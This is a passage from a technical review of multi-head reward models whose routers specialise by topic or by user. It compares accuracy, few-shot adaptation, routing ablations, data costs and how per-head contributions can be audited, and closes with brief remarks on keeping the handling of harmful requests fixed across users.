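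The paper then added three penalties to training. One pushes the router to use few heads for each prompt, another makes it use all the heads about equally overall, and the third discourages the heads from agreeing. The entropy fell to 0.157, and the heads began to specialise by subject. With no domain labels, the five heads covered all four categories in the data (academic, professional, cooking and fiction). On average, 85% of the 50 prompts sent most strongly to each head belonged to that head's main category.

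On more general data, 20 heads corresponded to tasks and topics, including competition maths, legal advice, summaries, code and harmful requests. None corresponded to a style or a type of person. The setup partly determined this result, because the router's only input is the prompt, the labels carry no user IDs, and the language model that described the heads was given only prompts.

In these experiments, dividing a reward model into heads specialised by domain did little for its overall accuracy. On the general data, a single head was right 83.5% of the time, the specialised heads 83.8%, and an ordinary mixture without the penalties 84.8%. The maths head was 32 percentage points more accurate on its own prompts than the average head, but that average includes heads that had specialised in other things. On the Reddit data, the specialised heads did slightly worse than the single head.

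Specialised heads did make the model easier to adapt. The researchers froze the heads and retrained the router on 50 examples of one quality at a time, such as humour or scientific rigour. Average accuracy on seven qualities rose by 25.8 points to 72.1% with the specialised heads, and by 9.6 points to 53.5% with the ordinary mixture. Five examples were enough for a gain of 14 points. When the researchers trained on Arena votes instead, the specialised heads reached 79.2% and the ordinary mixture 78.7%, so the advantage depends on the data.

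Heads divided by topic can adapt to a user's taste, probably because each head learns a different standard from its topic. For example, when the router adapted to factual accuracy, a head for summarising and extracting information from a text gained the most weight. For a user who wants accuracy everywhere, the model can then score other answers partly by the standard for summaries.

Adapting to a person is harder than adapting to a single quality, because a person may care about many qualities at once. In a test with five simulated users, each a blend of ten reward models, the specialised heads improved from 91.6% to 94.1% after 50 examples. An ordinary single-headed model scored 92.4% without adapting. The ordinary mixture and MiCRo both got slightly worse.

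### Switching off one kind of routing

To compare the two kinds of specialisation directly, we would need to test the same set of heads with four routers: one that ignores its input, one that uses only the prompt, one that uses only the user's history, and one that uses both. Several of these papers report some of the four, but none reports all four for a reward model.

When Park removed the router from MoF, accuracy on film tags fell from 62.7% to 60.0%. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests that each of 50 test users had one question in each of three runs. If so, removing the router led to four fewer correct answers out of 150. Changing how the system sampled users' histories during training had a larger effect.

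*Ask, Answer, and Detect* (2025) compares three routers over identical heads, but on a different task. It infers people's personalities by predicting their answers to a 60-item questionnaire. Macro-F1 rose from 85.1 with equal weights to 89.3 when the router received information about the person, and to 91.7 when it also received the question. No router received only the question.

Fradkin and colleagues provide the most complete comparison, although they route between language models rather than between heads. All their routers can see the answers except the one that gives each user a single model, so a fairer comparison has every router choose a model before any answer exists. Routing on the prompt alone then wins 50% of the time against the best single model, routing on a taste profile learned from 40 of the user's choices wins 53%, and routing on both wins 54%.

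| Test | Neither | Task only | Person only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a language model before it answers (win rate) | 50% | 50% | 53% | 54% |
| Choosing among ten finished answers (win rate) | 50% | 54% | – | 65% |
| Personality questionnaire (macro-F1) | 85.1 | – | 89.3 | 91.7 |
| Film tags (accuracy) | 60.0% | – | 62.7% | – |

The second row is closest to what a reward model does, which is score finished answers. The task-only router picks the answer the average person would like best on that prompt, much as a good pooled reward model would. By Fradkin and colleagues' measure, knowing the user accounts for 69% of the total gain. Their simulated platform could capture 58% of the difference between the two routers by learning each user's tastes from 40 choices.

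Knowing the person therefore seems to be worth more than knowing the task, although the simulation favours personal profiles because each user's style preferences differ from the average by the same amount in every domain. Fradkin and colleagues could fill the missing entry in that row by keeping each user's tastes but removing the prompt's effect on the average weights. This would show how much the domain shift contributes once the router knows the user.

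Telling the best single model what the user liked worked about as well as routing. Its answers won 68% of comparisons on 100 prompts, compared with 65% on the same prompts for the router that knew the user. Choosing among both the original answers and those written with these instructions won 77%. However, 42% of the gain from instructions, measured against a fresh answer without them, came from how users value links. The test also assumes that the platform already knows each user's tastes.

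### What the combination costs

A reward model can separate the effects of person and domain only if its labels come from identified annotators who each cover several domains, as in the studies of disagreement. With one anonymous label per pair, the model can't distinguish lasting disagreement between people from indecision, so its heads won't necessarily correspond to groups of people.

The data doesn't settle how many heads to use either. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, the descriptions fitted the heads best when there were 30, but the heads' specialised skill declined steadily as the number rose from 10 to 50. Shen and colleagues found that too few heads reduced accuracy and too many made the router harder to train.

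Dividing a user's labels by domain also leaves very few in each. Suppose a user casts 30 votes spread evenly over 20 domains, and half of the variation in people's taste for length is general and half is specific to each domain. With the Arena estimates used earlier, a separate profile for each domain would account for about 3% of the variation in tastes in that domain. A single profile for all domains would account for about 13%, even though it ignores the domain-specific half. Separate profiles would match the single profile only after more than 800 votes per user. A better method would start from the general profile and adjust it using the votes in each domain, but with 30 votes the adjustments would be tiny.

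Auditing becomes harder too, because the same answer can get a different score for each user. The router's weights don't show what a head rewards, so *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) examines each head's contribution, which is its weight times its score. A head with a weight of 0.1 that scores one answer 8 points above another contributes 0.8 to the gap between them. A head with a weight of 0.9 that scores them 0.5 points apart contributes 0.45, so the head with the smaller weight affects the comparison more.

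Shen and colleagues suggest testing each head on safety data and switching off any that prefer harmful answers. Adapting the router could still weaken a model's judgement of safety, as with the personal weights discussed earlier. Three of the 20 heads in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* handle harmful or illegal requests, and a developer could keep the weights on such prompts the same for every user.
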